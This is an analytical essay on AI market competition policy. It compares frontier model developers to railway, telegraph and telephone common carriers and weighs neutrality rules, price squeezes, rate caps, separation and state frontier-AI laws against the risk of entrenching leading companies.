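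Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition, partly because a few companies control the chips and computing services that every model needs. A business that leaves a model developer for an open-weight model can still depend on that developer's parent company for computing services.

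### The harm a short lead can do

If the leading company changes rapidly, the market may become a serial monopoly, in which one company dominates for a few months and then another takes over. A customer that the first company refuses may not be able to wait for the second.

Suppose a developer has the only model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and its rivals need six months to catch up. It sells access to one security company and refuses that company's main competitor. By the time the competitor can buy access to an equally good model, the favoured company may have signed up most of the large customers on three-year contracts.

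The OECD similarly argues that if developers share their most capable models with only some customers, they may strengthen companies that are already large in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity or finance. Safety can be a good reason to limit access, as Anthropic argued when it withheld Mythos Preview, but the chosen partners still get a head start.

The oil industry offers a possible precedent. The South Improvement Company's rebate contract never took effect. But if fear of it persuaded even some of Cleveland's refiners to sell to Standard Oil, the brief threat of that contract changed the industry for decades.

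Goldstein and Salib think short leads over rivals are mostly useful. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from an invention for a while. A developer that leads for six months earns high profits until its rivals catch up, and then it has to invent something else. This is a good argument for letting the leader charge a high price, but a weaker one for letting it refuse particular customers, since it could usually earn its reward by charging everyone that price.

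Leads may also grow longer. The risks listed by the OECD include models that help to improve themselves and leaders whose experience keeps them ahead. Outsiders would find this hard to predict, because a developer could use a withheld model for its own research long before anyone could buy it.

Serial monopoly therefore weakens the case for rate regulation, because a regulator would need months to calculate a fair price that competition might soon undercut. It weakens the case against favouritism less, but enforcement would have to be much faster than in the past, when the *Call* took ten years to win its dispute with Western Union.

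### A telephone network does not write the conversation

David Lawrence, the policy director of the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, compared generative AI with the telephone in a 2024 symposium essay, *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI*. He notes that both need a large investment before the first customer can use them, and that customers then reach them through cheaper devices or applications. But telephone networks are "merely passive pipes", while a model produces the content itself.

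The old duty to serve required companies to carry their customers' messages. A rule that made AI developers answer every request would go further, because their own products would write the answers. A telephone company does not compose a caller's threat, but a model that explains how to build a weapon produces the instructions itself. Equal treatment is also harder to check. A telegraph customer could compare the message delivered with the message sent, but a model's answer has no original to compare it with.

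The Associated Press is more like a model developer than Western Union is, because it wrote and selected the news it sold. In 1900 and 1945, courts still limited its freedom to turn newspapers away, without telling it what to write. A company that produces content can therefore still have a duty to treat customers fairly.

Lawrence draws two other lessons from the telephone. The first is that a market with high fixed costs can support several companies. The United States has three large mobile networks and some smaller ones, each with expensive equipment covering much of the same area. The market for frontier models has fit this pattern so far.

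His other lesson concerns vertical integration. The Bell System used its control of local lines to keep other companies out of the equipment business, where competition should have been easier. For years it forbade customers to attach another company's device to its lines. Regulators began to relax this rule in the 1960s, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. AT&T's local telephone companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer in 1982, when AT&T agreed to give them up, and 58 per cent four years later.

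Open access to the telephone network also helped an industry nobody had planned for. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years* (2026) describes how government researchers built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, on existing telephone lines.

A newcomer can build an AI application for much less than it costs to train a frontier model, but, like Windsurf, it depends on a model developer that may sell a competing application. Lawrence suggests that developers could use app stores and restrictive licences much as Bell used its ban on attachments. The railway and telephone lessons apply well here, because a supplier can have a motive to harm a competitor without being a permanent monopoly.

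### How close must the resemblance be?

Sitaraman's answer to the objection that models differ from railways is that public-utility law never used a strict checklist. Lawmakers reasoned by family resemblance, grouping businesses that shared overlapping features but may have had no single feature in common. At various times the group included blacksmiths, grain elevators and insurers. Its members usually sold services that other businesses needed, and factors such as high fixed costs, network effects or the trouble of switching usually limited competition.

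Frontier models have several of these features. They are inputs to many other businesses, only a few companies lead the market, and some customers would find it costly to switch. A single difference from railways therefore doesn't settle whether the comparison holds, but the similarities don't show which railway rules to copy. For example, the Interstate Commerce Commission thought trucks were enough like railways to need licences and minimum rates, and customers paid more as a result.

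In *Common Carriage's Domain*, Yoo (2018) examines where common carriage has worked and identifies five conditions that help it succeed, as part of an argument against applying it to internet providers.

| Condition | Problem if it is missing | Do frontier models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product is a commodity | The seller can cut quality to get around a price cap | No |
| Connections with other products are simple | The seller can obstruct rivals in many small ways | Partly, since much software only sends and receives text |
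| The technology is stable and uniform | Regulators cannot tell which price differences reflect costs | No |
| The network is complete | Price caps discourage new construction | No |
| Demand for each company's service is steady | Rates based on past sales produce windfalls or losses | No |

Cable television shows the first problem. When American regulators capped the price of basic service, bills fell, but companies also changed the number and quality of channels. Studies that adjusted for quality found that customers were paying more for what they got. A model developer under a price cap could use less computing power for each answer, and customers might take months to notice.

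The second problem affected AT&T's early competitors in long-distance calling. Regulators told AT&T to connect them to its local network on equal terms, but it could still delay their orders or make their customers dial extra digits. Requests to a model are simpler than connections to a phone network, but they become more complicated when a customer wants the developer to adapt the model or let it operate other software.

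Yoo's conditions give strong reason not to set prices for models. They are less convincing as a test of every equal-treatment rule, because the railways of 1887 did not meet them either. Companies were still laying track, traffic rose and fell with the economy, and freight varied widely, from coal to furniture. Congress still banned rebates, and the rates paid by large and small shippers eventually became more equal. Yoo leaves open how to judge an industry that meets only some of the conditions.

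### Chips, clouds, models and applications

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers. From bottom to top, they are chips, cloud computing (the rental of computers in large data centres), models, and the applications that people use.

The chip layer is the most concentrated. In 2023, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main chips used for AI. This is a bottleneck, but chips differ from railway transport because a customer can buy them, keep them and resell them. Nvidia also has to keep improving its product, and Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take some of its business.

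Cloud computing is the part of the AI industry that most resembles a railway. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 74 per cent of the market in 2023. Like a railway, a data centre is expensive to build, hard to move, and often short of capacity. An hour on a particular type of chip is also more uniform than a model's answer, which makes unequal prices and service easier to detect. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, January 2026) found that computing power was still the most significant bottleneck in generative AI.

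The cloud companies also have a conflict of interest that the railways had. They rent computers to model developers, own shares in some of those developers, and sell their own models. A developer that rents from Google or Microsoft may therefore be competing with its supplier, much as an independent coal mine competed with a mine owned by the railway that carried its coal.

The comparison with railways and telegraphs has limits. There are three large suppliers rather than one, and the OECD cautions that concentration alone does not show that companies are harming competition. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. Badly designed price controls could discourage some of this investment, which would prolong the shortage.

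The model layer is only sometimes a bottleneck. Customers with ordinary work can choose among many models, including some they can download, but a customer that needs an ability found only in one new or withheld model has no alternative, at least until other models catch up. Application companies are the least like railways, because their market is cheap to enter, but they are also the most likely to need protection from favouritism by companies in the layers below.

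## What would an equal-access rule for models do?

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan published a sample federal statute to protect application companies from this kind of favouritism. It is a neutrality rule, meaning a nondiscrimination rule for companies that sell access to AI models. It would outlaw open favouritism, but a developer could comply fully and still price a competitor out of business, and the rules that would prevent this have drawbacks too.

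### The sample statute and its ancestors

Nearly every clause resembles a rule or a dispute from the railway, telegraph or telephone business.

| Clause in the sample statute | Ancestor | How the ancestor fared |
|---|---|---|
| No unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers | Sections 2 and 3 of the 1887 Act | Rebates continued for years, and courts narrowed the related short-haul clause |
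| Equal treatment of the developer's own affiliates | A 1906 ruling on a railway that sold coal | Congress went further the same year with the commodities clause |
| No favouring affiliates when capacity is short | The common-law duty to take customers' goods in turn | Customers had to sue after the harm was done |
| No bundling with unrelated products | Bell's ban on other companies' telephones | Regulators relaxed the ban and equipment makers multiplied |
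| No fees for switching models or using several | The Associated Press's fines for buying rival news | Illinois struck down the restriction, and the Associated Press moved to New York |
| No using a customer's confidential information to compete with it | The South Improvement contract's daily waybills | The contract collapsed before any court ruled on it |
| Published prices and policies | Railway tariffs | Shippers could compare prices, but so could rival railways |
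| Exceptions for security and misuse | A carrier's lawful grounds for refusing service | Courts and agencies often had to decide whether the danger was real |

The main clause bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in prices, discounts and free trials. It also covers speed, reliability, access to new versions, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send. Ramzanali and Rajan modelled it on the Communications Act of 1934.

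Ramzanali and Rajan do not define "similarly situated", and the history of railway regulation shows how much can depend on such words. In the Alabama Midland case, the railways persuaded the Supreme Court that competition at Montgomery made circumstances there different from those at Troy. Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access to its models. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to belong to OpenAI was not in the same situation as its other customers.

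The ban applies to customers that the developer owns, invests in or partners with, and to customers that have invested in the developer. Its closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York, N.H. & Hartford R. Co. v. ICC* (1906). The Interstate Commerce Commission complained that the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway was carrying coal from West Virginia, for delivery to another railway in Connecticut, at less than the published rates. The Court held that a railway could not sell and deliver coal at a price too low to cover the coal, the delivery and the railway's published freight rate.

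The modern clause protects one "customer" against another, so it may not cover the most important case, a developer using its own model. A developer that runs its own coding product, for example, does not buy access from itself. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly want to cover a developer's own uses, so the clause should mention those uses explicitly.

The statute does not require anyone to sell a model, so a developer that keeps a model for internal use would owe outsiders nothing. If the developer shared the model with a few partners, an excluded company could complain, but it would have to show that it was similarly situated to those partners.

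Ramzanali and Rajan do not settle who would enforce the rule. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties. A private lawsuit did not work well for one coal company, which shipped 190,655 tons over the Pennsylvania Railroad between 1894 and 1901 while other dealers on the same route got rebates. In 1904 it sued for the difference of $37,268, about 20 cents a ton. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it could recover only the damage it could prove it had suffered. A startup whose requests ran slowly would likewise have to show which customers it lost and why.

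### An equal price that shuts out a rival

Suppose a developer sells access to its model for $8 per coding task and sells its own coding product for $9 per task. Everything else a coding product needs, such as software and customer support, costs $2 per task. A rival that buys access at the same $8 has total costs of $10, so it loses $1 on every task if it matches the developer's price.

The developer has treated everyone alike. It could even charge its own coding division the listed $8 and let the division report the same $1 loss, because the $8 would stay within the company. Yoo argues that, for this reason, a nondiscrimination rule that doesn't control rates cannot stop an integrated company from excluding its competitors.

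This tactic is called a price squeeze, and it costs the developer money at first. If running the model costs $3 a task, the developer earns $4 when it makes the sale itself and $5 when the rival makes it. Taking a million tasks from the rival therefore costs the developer $1 million. If the rival then closes and the developer raises its price to $11, the developer earns $6 a task, which is $1 more than it earned by supplying the rival. It must sell a million tasks at the new price to recover the $1 million.

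That may never happen. If another developer offers a comparable model at $6 a task, the rival can switch, match the $9 price and make $1. A squeeze is most dangerous when only one model can do the job. A low price can also have an innocent purpose, such as attracting people who have never used a coding agent.

American antitrust law offers the rival little help. In *Pacific Bell Telephone v. linkLine Comm* (2009), internet companies complained that a telephone company had squeezed them between its wholesale and retail prices. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the price squeeze as an antitrust claim in its own right. According to *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, a squeezed company can still try to prove either that antitrust law obliged the seller to supply it or that the retail price was predatory, which roughly means below cost. In the example, the developer's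 $9 price is well above its own cost of $5.

The FCC had ordered Pacific Bell to sell the wholesale service, but Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc* explains that such an order does not create a duty under antitrust law. A neutrality statute would probably not create an antitrust duty either, so a squeezed company would have to rely on the statute itself. The sample text contains no test for a squeeze, but a court might read one into the ban on "undue or unreasonable preference", since the 1906 coal ruling read a similar test into the railway Act.

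### Accounting tests, price caps and separation

An accounting test would codify the coal ruling by requiring the developer to charge at least the access price plus its other costs for its own product. In the example, the developer would have to raise its product's price to $10 or cut the access price to $7.

| Rule | Access price | Coding product's price | Developer earns on its own sale | Developer earns on a sale to the rival | Rival earns |
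|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access price only | $8 | $9 | $4 | $5 | –$1 |
| Accounting test, product price raised | $8 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Accounting test, access price cut | $7 | $9 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Access price capped at $5 | $5 | $9 | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Separate coding company that breaks even | $8 | $10 | – | $5 | $0 |

The test ends the squeeze by stopping the developer from earning less on its own sale than it would by supplying the rival. But the developer chooses how to comply, and if it raises its product's price, its customers pay $1 more. The test also depends on knowing the developer's other costs. If those costs were actually $1 a task, the $9 price would pass the test, and the rival would be losing money because it was less efficient than the developer.

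Subscriptions make the calculation harder. At a cost of $10 a task, a $20 monthly subscription covers a customer who runs two tasks a month, but not one who runs thirty. A regulator would have to average over all subscribers, whose usage changes with every new model.

Rate regulation would cap the access price. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* calls for treating AI as a utility, which traditionally includes control of rates. With a cap of $5, the rival could match the $9 price and make $2 a task. But the developer would now earn $2 a task by supplying the rival and $4 by taking its customer, which would give it a new reason to serve the rival slowly or delay its access to new versions. The cap would therefore also need rules on quality, and someone would have to check that the developer followed them.

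The regulator would also have to justify the $5. Suppose the developer spent $1 billion on computing to train the model and expects to sell 500 million tasks. Training then adds $2 per task to the $3 running cost. But if training methods keep improving at the rate Goldstein and Salib reported, a newcomer could train an equally good model two years later for $125 million, or 25 cents per task.

Regulators have long disagreed about whether to base rates on the original cost of a company's property or the cost of replacing it. The Supreme Court held in 1898 that the Constitution entitled regulated companies to rates based on the "fair value" of their property, by which it meant replacement cost. According to the Cato Institute article on common carriage, regulators later mostly went back to original cost, because replacement costs led to endless argument. The choice matters less for water pipes,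 whose technology changes slowly. For this model, the cap would be either $5 or $3.25, depending on which cost regulators used.

Structural separation would make the coding product an independent company. The $8 would then be a real expense for its owners, who would lose $1 on each task sold at $9, so the company would probably raise its price to at least $10. The model developer would earn $5 whichever company made the sale, so it would have no reason to prefer either buyer.

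Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. They would most like to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. They would also keep nondiscrimination rules, because a separated company can still choose its customers or charge some of them too much.

Separation can reduce efficiency. Yoo cites a survey of research which found that integration under one owner is usually efficient for consumers as well as companies. For example, a developer that runs its own coding product can see where its model fails and fix it sooner.

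The break-up of the Bell System gives some evidence on the other side. Lawrence reports that inventors filed more telecommunications patents afterwards, and more varied ones, while Bell's own laboratory produced as many high-quality patents as before. Computing was also improving quickly in the 1980s, so the break-up may not have been the only cause. Bell had controlled more than 85 per cent of local telephone service, a much larger share than any model developer holds.

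### Which customers are alike?

To enforce equal treatment, a regulator must decide whether two customers are buying the same thing and, if not, how large a price gap the difference justifies. Yoo describes how hard this became in telecommunications. In 1993 a federal appeals court accepted lower prices for service packages that a carrier had negotiated with large businesses, because each package met one customer's needs and so counted as a different product. Large buyers of AI models also want special terms, such as a version trained on their own data, and if every special contract counts as a different product, secret rebates become legal again.

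Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers sell different tiers of service at different prices on the open market. A discount for requests that can wait until night, when computers are idle, would reflect a real saving, and a small company could use it too. But a developer could write a tier's conditions to fit one favoured customer, as the railways did in the South Improvement contract.

Different prices are sometimes good for customers. Suppose a hospital would pay $12 for a task and a charity would pay $5, and the task costs $3 to run. If the developer must set a single price, it earns the most by charging $12, which the charity won't pay. If it can charge the charity $5 instead, it still earns $9 from the hospital and earns another $2 from the charity. The sample statute would allow this only if the hospital and the charity were not similarly situated. A clearer rule would permit discounts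 for any group, such as charities or universities, as long as every member of the group could get them.

### Sharing scarce computers

Suppose a developer can run 100 million tasks a day, but outside customers want 90 million and its own products need 60 million. If the developer serves its own products first, outside customers get 40 million tasks. If it cuts everyone by one third, outside customers get 60 million and its own products get 40 million.

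The sample statute bans a developer from using limited capacity to favour its affiliates, which suggests equal cuts for everyone. But customers could then inflate their requests to get a larger share, and an emergency room would lose as much as a video game. Selling guaranteed capacity at a higher price would better separate urgent requests from the rest. The higher price would not, however, restrain the developer's own products, because their payments would stay inside the company, as in the squeeze. A workable rule might let outside customers buy priority and limit the developer's own products to a fixed share of capacity.

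It is also unclear how the statute would apply to training. A developer that moves half its computers to training its next model leaves less capacity for everyone, which may not be unfair. But its own products will probably get the new model first, and at that point the clause on access to new versions would matter more than the clause on capacity.

### What published prices reveal

A public price list would let rival sellers watch one another's prices, as railway tariffs did. Suppose three developers all charge $8, and one wants to offer $7 to a customer that buys ten million tasks. A private offer may win the customer before the others react, but if the developer must publish the discount, they can match it the same day, so it has less reason to offer it. The Cato Institute article quotes the FCC's own warning that "regulated competition all too often becomes cartel management".

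The FCC's warning applies less to the sample statute than to the old telephone tariffs. Telephone companies had to announce price changes in advance, and competitors often used the procedure to oppose price cuts. The sample statute requires no notice or approval, and developers already publish most of their API prices. But it would newly expose discounted prices, which sellers most need to see if they want to avoid undercutting one another.

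Developers could instead report individual contracts privately to an agency, which could compare them. This would keep the terms hidden from rival developers, but a startup could not check for itself whether it was paying more than its competitor.

Publishing prices and terms may also deprive newcomers of an advantage. When new companies began to compete in local telephone service, they could tailor prices and terms to each business customer, while the established companies had to follow published tariffs. The sample statute has no size threshold, so new model developers would lose this freedom along with established ones.

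### Network sharing after 1996

Critics of access rules often cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at low, regulated rates, so that newcomers could compete without first laying their own lines.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, judge that the leasing rules achieved little. Both worked at the FCC in the years after the Act. The agency wrote broad leasing rules in 1996 and again in 1999 and 2003, and courts repeatedly found that it had not justified their costs. One court called the result "completely synthetic competition". Newcomers could profit by reselling the old network, and both they and its owners had less reason to build something better. Mobile and cable companies with their own networks eventually displaced the landline.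 Nearly all American households had landline voice service in 1996, but only about a quarter have it now.

Yoo explains that a newcomer with a right to lease can wait to see which investments succeed and then rent only those, while the owner pays for the failures. In AI, a competitor could let others pay for failed training runs and buy access to the one model that worked.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) views the Act more favorably. It praises Congress for focusing on who controlled the chokepoints instead of trying to predict the technology, and it recommends equal access to AI models, subject to security and safety. But it accepts that large companies eventually won and that AT&T has, in key respects, reassembled itself. So even this sympathetic account does not show that leasing created lasting competitors.

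A neutrality rule resembles the 1996 Act less than critics suggest. The Act forced companies to share their property at a price regulators chose, whereas the sample statute lets a developer choose its own price as long as it charges everyone the same. In the earlier example, the developer would still earn $5 on every task it sold to a rival, so it would keep most of its reward for building a good model. An accounting test would somewhat limit its freedom to set prices. A price cap would bring the rule close to the 1996 Act and expose it to the same criticism.

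Equal treatment alone is unlikely to discourage investment much, but it does not stop a price squeeze. The controls that would help a squeezed rival most are also the most likely to discourage investment. An accounting test is probably the best compromise for legislators where one company has the only suitable model. If several good models compete, a squeeze is less likely to be profitable and the test may not be worth its cost.

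### Dangerous customers and free speech

The sample statute lets a developer refuse foreign adversaries and organisations on government security lists, and obey other laws. Another exception was meant to let developers act against fraud and other abuse, but it contains a drafting error. Read literally, it means that the law does not require a developer to guard against malicious activity, when it should mean that the law does not prevent a developer from doing so.

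Even a repaired exception would be easy to misuse, because a developer that wanted to drop a competitor could say it had noticed suspicious requests. One test, suggested by the disputes over chlorine and bucket shops, is whether someone without a commercial interest has judged the danger. The required list of refusal policies would help a little, since a customer could point out that the developer had never applied a policy to anyone else. A better safeguard would be to make the developer prove the risk and show that its own products follow the same rule.

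Some rules apply to everybody but mainly affect competitors. A ban on distillation (training one model on another's answers), for instance, affects a company building its own model far more than a law firm. The ban may still be reasonable, since equal access would otherwise make copying easier.

Developers might also object that the government would be forcing them to speak. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that went against her beliefs. Like the designer, models write something new for each customer, so a developer could argue that it should not have to write for a political campaign it opposes.

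Other rulings favour regulation. The Court upheld a requirement for cable companies to carry local television stations in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), and it rejected the Associated Press's free-press argument in 1945. A rule on prices, speed and discounts is much like the regulation in those cases, because it leaves the developer free to decide what its model will and will not write, so long as the same policy applies to everyone. A rule that required models to answer every lawful request would be much harder to defend. The difficult cases fall between these two kinds of rule, such as when a developer turns away a lawful organisation because of its views. The sample statute has no exception for such refusals, and it is uncertain how a court would rule.

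### Standard connections

Another approach is to make it easier for customers to leave. The FCC weakened Bell's ban on other companies' devices in its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, and regulators eventually settled on a standard telephone jack, so that any manufacturer could build a device that connected to Bell's network.

Lawrence treats this change as a model for AI, but he overstates its effect when he credits it with new products such as the answering machine, the fax machine and the computer modem. Versions of all three existed before 1968, though they became much easier to sell afterwards. The first surge in equipment makers came before the standard jack had spread, so the right to connect probably explains the surge better than the jack does.

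Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API that several developers would support, so that an application built for an OpenAI model could send its requests to a Google model instead. This would weaken a price squeeze without anyone having to calculate costs. The rival that loses $1 a task when it pays $8 for access could switch to the $6 model within days.

A telephone jack only had to carry a signal, but two models that accept the same request can give quite different answers. An application company that switched models would still have to test its product again and rewrite many of its instructions. A fixed standard could also become outdated, because developers keep adding new ways for models to use other software.

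The record of such rules is mixed. Nuechterlein and Shelanski count number portability, the right to keep a telephone number when changing companies, as a clear success of the 1996 Act. It cost the telephone companies a modest amount and removed a nuisance that had kept customers from leaving. A rule for AI could let application companies take their data and settings when they switch model providers.

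Requiring rival messaging services to connect worked less well. The FCC made AOL promise to connect with rivals in 2001 but dropped the requirement two years later, partly because people were happy to use several services at once. Many application companies already buy from several model developers, so they would gain less from a compulsory standard than telephone equipment makers did. A standard would not help them at all if only one model could do the work.

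### A public supplier

A government could also offer access itself. A public model at $6 a task would save the squeezed rival as a private one would, and it would remain available if the private developers all raised their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose public cloud computing, which researchers and new developers could use without depending on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They point to Japan, which was building a public supercomputer for AI companies in 2023. They also suggest a cooperative cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government.

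The proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States shows how such a plan can go wrong. It would offer researchers a mix of resources, including time on commercial clouds. If most of the money went to those clouds, the government would be paying the large companies it meant to compete with.

Public computing capacity is a more realistic goal than a public frontier model. The telegraph wires that Britain's Post Office bought in 1870 lasted for years. Unless the government kept paying to train new models, a public model would fall behind within months, and application companies would go back to the private developers.

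## Would regulation entrench the leading AI companies?

Trucking licences protected companies that were already in business, and badly designed AI rules could do the same. They could cost small developers too much, require official permission to launch a model, turn the leading companies' practices into legal standards, or leave officials dependent on those companies for expertise and staff. So far there is little evidence that American AI rules have kept a newcomer out, but much better evidence that the leading companies have influenced what the rules require.

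### Small developers and the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

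All three states use the same two thresholds, one for the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model and one for the developer's annual revenue. Only companies above the revenue threshold owe the heaviest duties.

| | Operations used in training | Revenue | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Optional |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Optional |
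| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Every year from 2028 |
| European Union | Over 10²⁵ | No test | Expected of companies that signed a voluntary code, with exceptions |

Very few companies meet both American tests. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts only OpenAI and xAI, based on outside estimates of how much computing each model took.

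Suppose the heaviest duties cost each covered developer $5 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend 0.8 per cent. A newcomer with $100 million would not be covered and would spend nothing. The law would burden both established companies more than the newcomer, but it would favour the larger of the two over the one just above the threshold. Fixed fines have a similar effect. In Illinois they go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

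The state AI laws put most of the compliance work on companies that are already large, unlike the trucking law, which favoured existing trucking companies. This is a good reply to the claim that any AI regulation helps incumbents.

The drawback of the exemption is that a small developer may build a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that covered only the most expensive models. New York's law originally also covered some cheaper models trained on a larger model's answers, but legislators dropped that provision in March 2026.

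The thresholds may also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection of about 30 notable models above the training threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It warns of a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But the projection counts models, not companies, and a developer would still need $500 million in revenue before the heaviest duties applied.

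The Free State Foundation (2026) argues instead that having up to 51 inconsistent laws burdens startups most. That is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general, which cover subjects from chatbots to hiring, but it doesn't describe the three frontier laws well, because they share their main definitions and exempt most startups from their heaviest duties.

Nobody can yet measure how New York's amended law and the Illinois law will affect competition, including how many developers will enter or leave the market because of them, since neither takes effect until January 2027.

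### Permission to launch

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the three states requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

California may move closer to entry control. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and the power to shut down an AI system in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The shutdown power would apply to models that already exist, but the oversight would work as a licence if developers needed approval before each launch. Waiting for approval would be harder for a startup with no other model to sell than for an established company, which could earn money from its older models.

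### The dispute over open-weight models

The clearest recent dispute over market entry began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The press reported that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not. The head of a startup association said a ban on open-weights models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

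Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied that it had ever advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026), he accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He argued that a ban would not stop criminals or foreign armies, since they are not American businesses.

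Amodei supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*).

Critics thought these measures would have much of the effect of a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that distillation is a way of learning from other people's work, as all the leading developers have done, and that restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese tools. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, said Anthropic was in effect advocating a ban.

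Whether they are right depends largely on what the safety test measures. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model can both help a beginner break into a bank's computers, and both come with filters that stop 99 such requests in 100. Anyone who downloads the open model can remove its filters. Both models would pass a test of the models as released. Only the open one would fail a test that took tampering into account, and both would fail a test of their abilities without filters.

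The test that accounts for tampering has a sound safety rationale. Amodei points out that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model and can never withdraw it. But the same test would remove some of the lowest-priced competition for Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models. The signatories had commercial motives too, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers that run open models.

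The federal testing framework that followed in August is some evidence against regulatory capture by Anthropic. It exempted American companies' open-weight models, although Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models.

### Laws that follow company practice

CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that matched what companies were already doing became law. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, after strong opposition from industry. New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluations from their bill after fierce opposition. California legislators added such a requirement to a bill in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote.

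Anthropic published its own proposal to inform these bills while states were debating them. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws. Such a law could let companies that had helped soften the state bills operate under similar terms nationwide.

This is fairly strong evidence of influence, but the companies did not get everything. Illinois kept the audits, and the state laws include security measures that were missing from Anthropic's proposal. The companies' role is closer to that of the railways in the 1887 Act, which others had started, than in the Elkins Act, which a railway's lawyer drafted.

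The removal of the audits is weaker evidence of entrenchment. It saved OpenAI money, but it would also save a fast-growing rival money. The public may get too little protection without any newcomer being worse off. A standard would entrench the leaders if they could meet it cheaply and others could not, for example if it required the kind of large internal safety department that only they have.

### Who has the knowledge and the money?

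Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, California's law relies on them to design their own safety practices, and the government checks what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to carrying out such laws, defends this arrangement. Of the 18 people it lists as authors and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they came after the work and do not show that anyone slanted it.

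Congress has a similar problem. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Congress learns about AI from briefings paid for by companies, because many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the most at stake.

Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million in 2025 and almost as much in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $26 million in 2025. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company.

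Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of those groups do not disclose their donors, so the true total may be higher.

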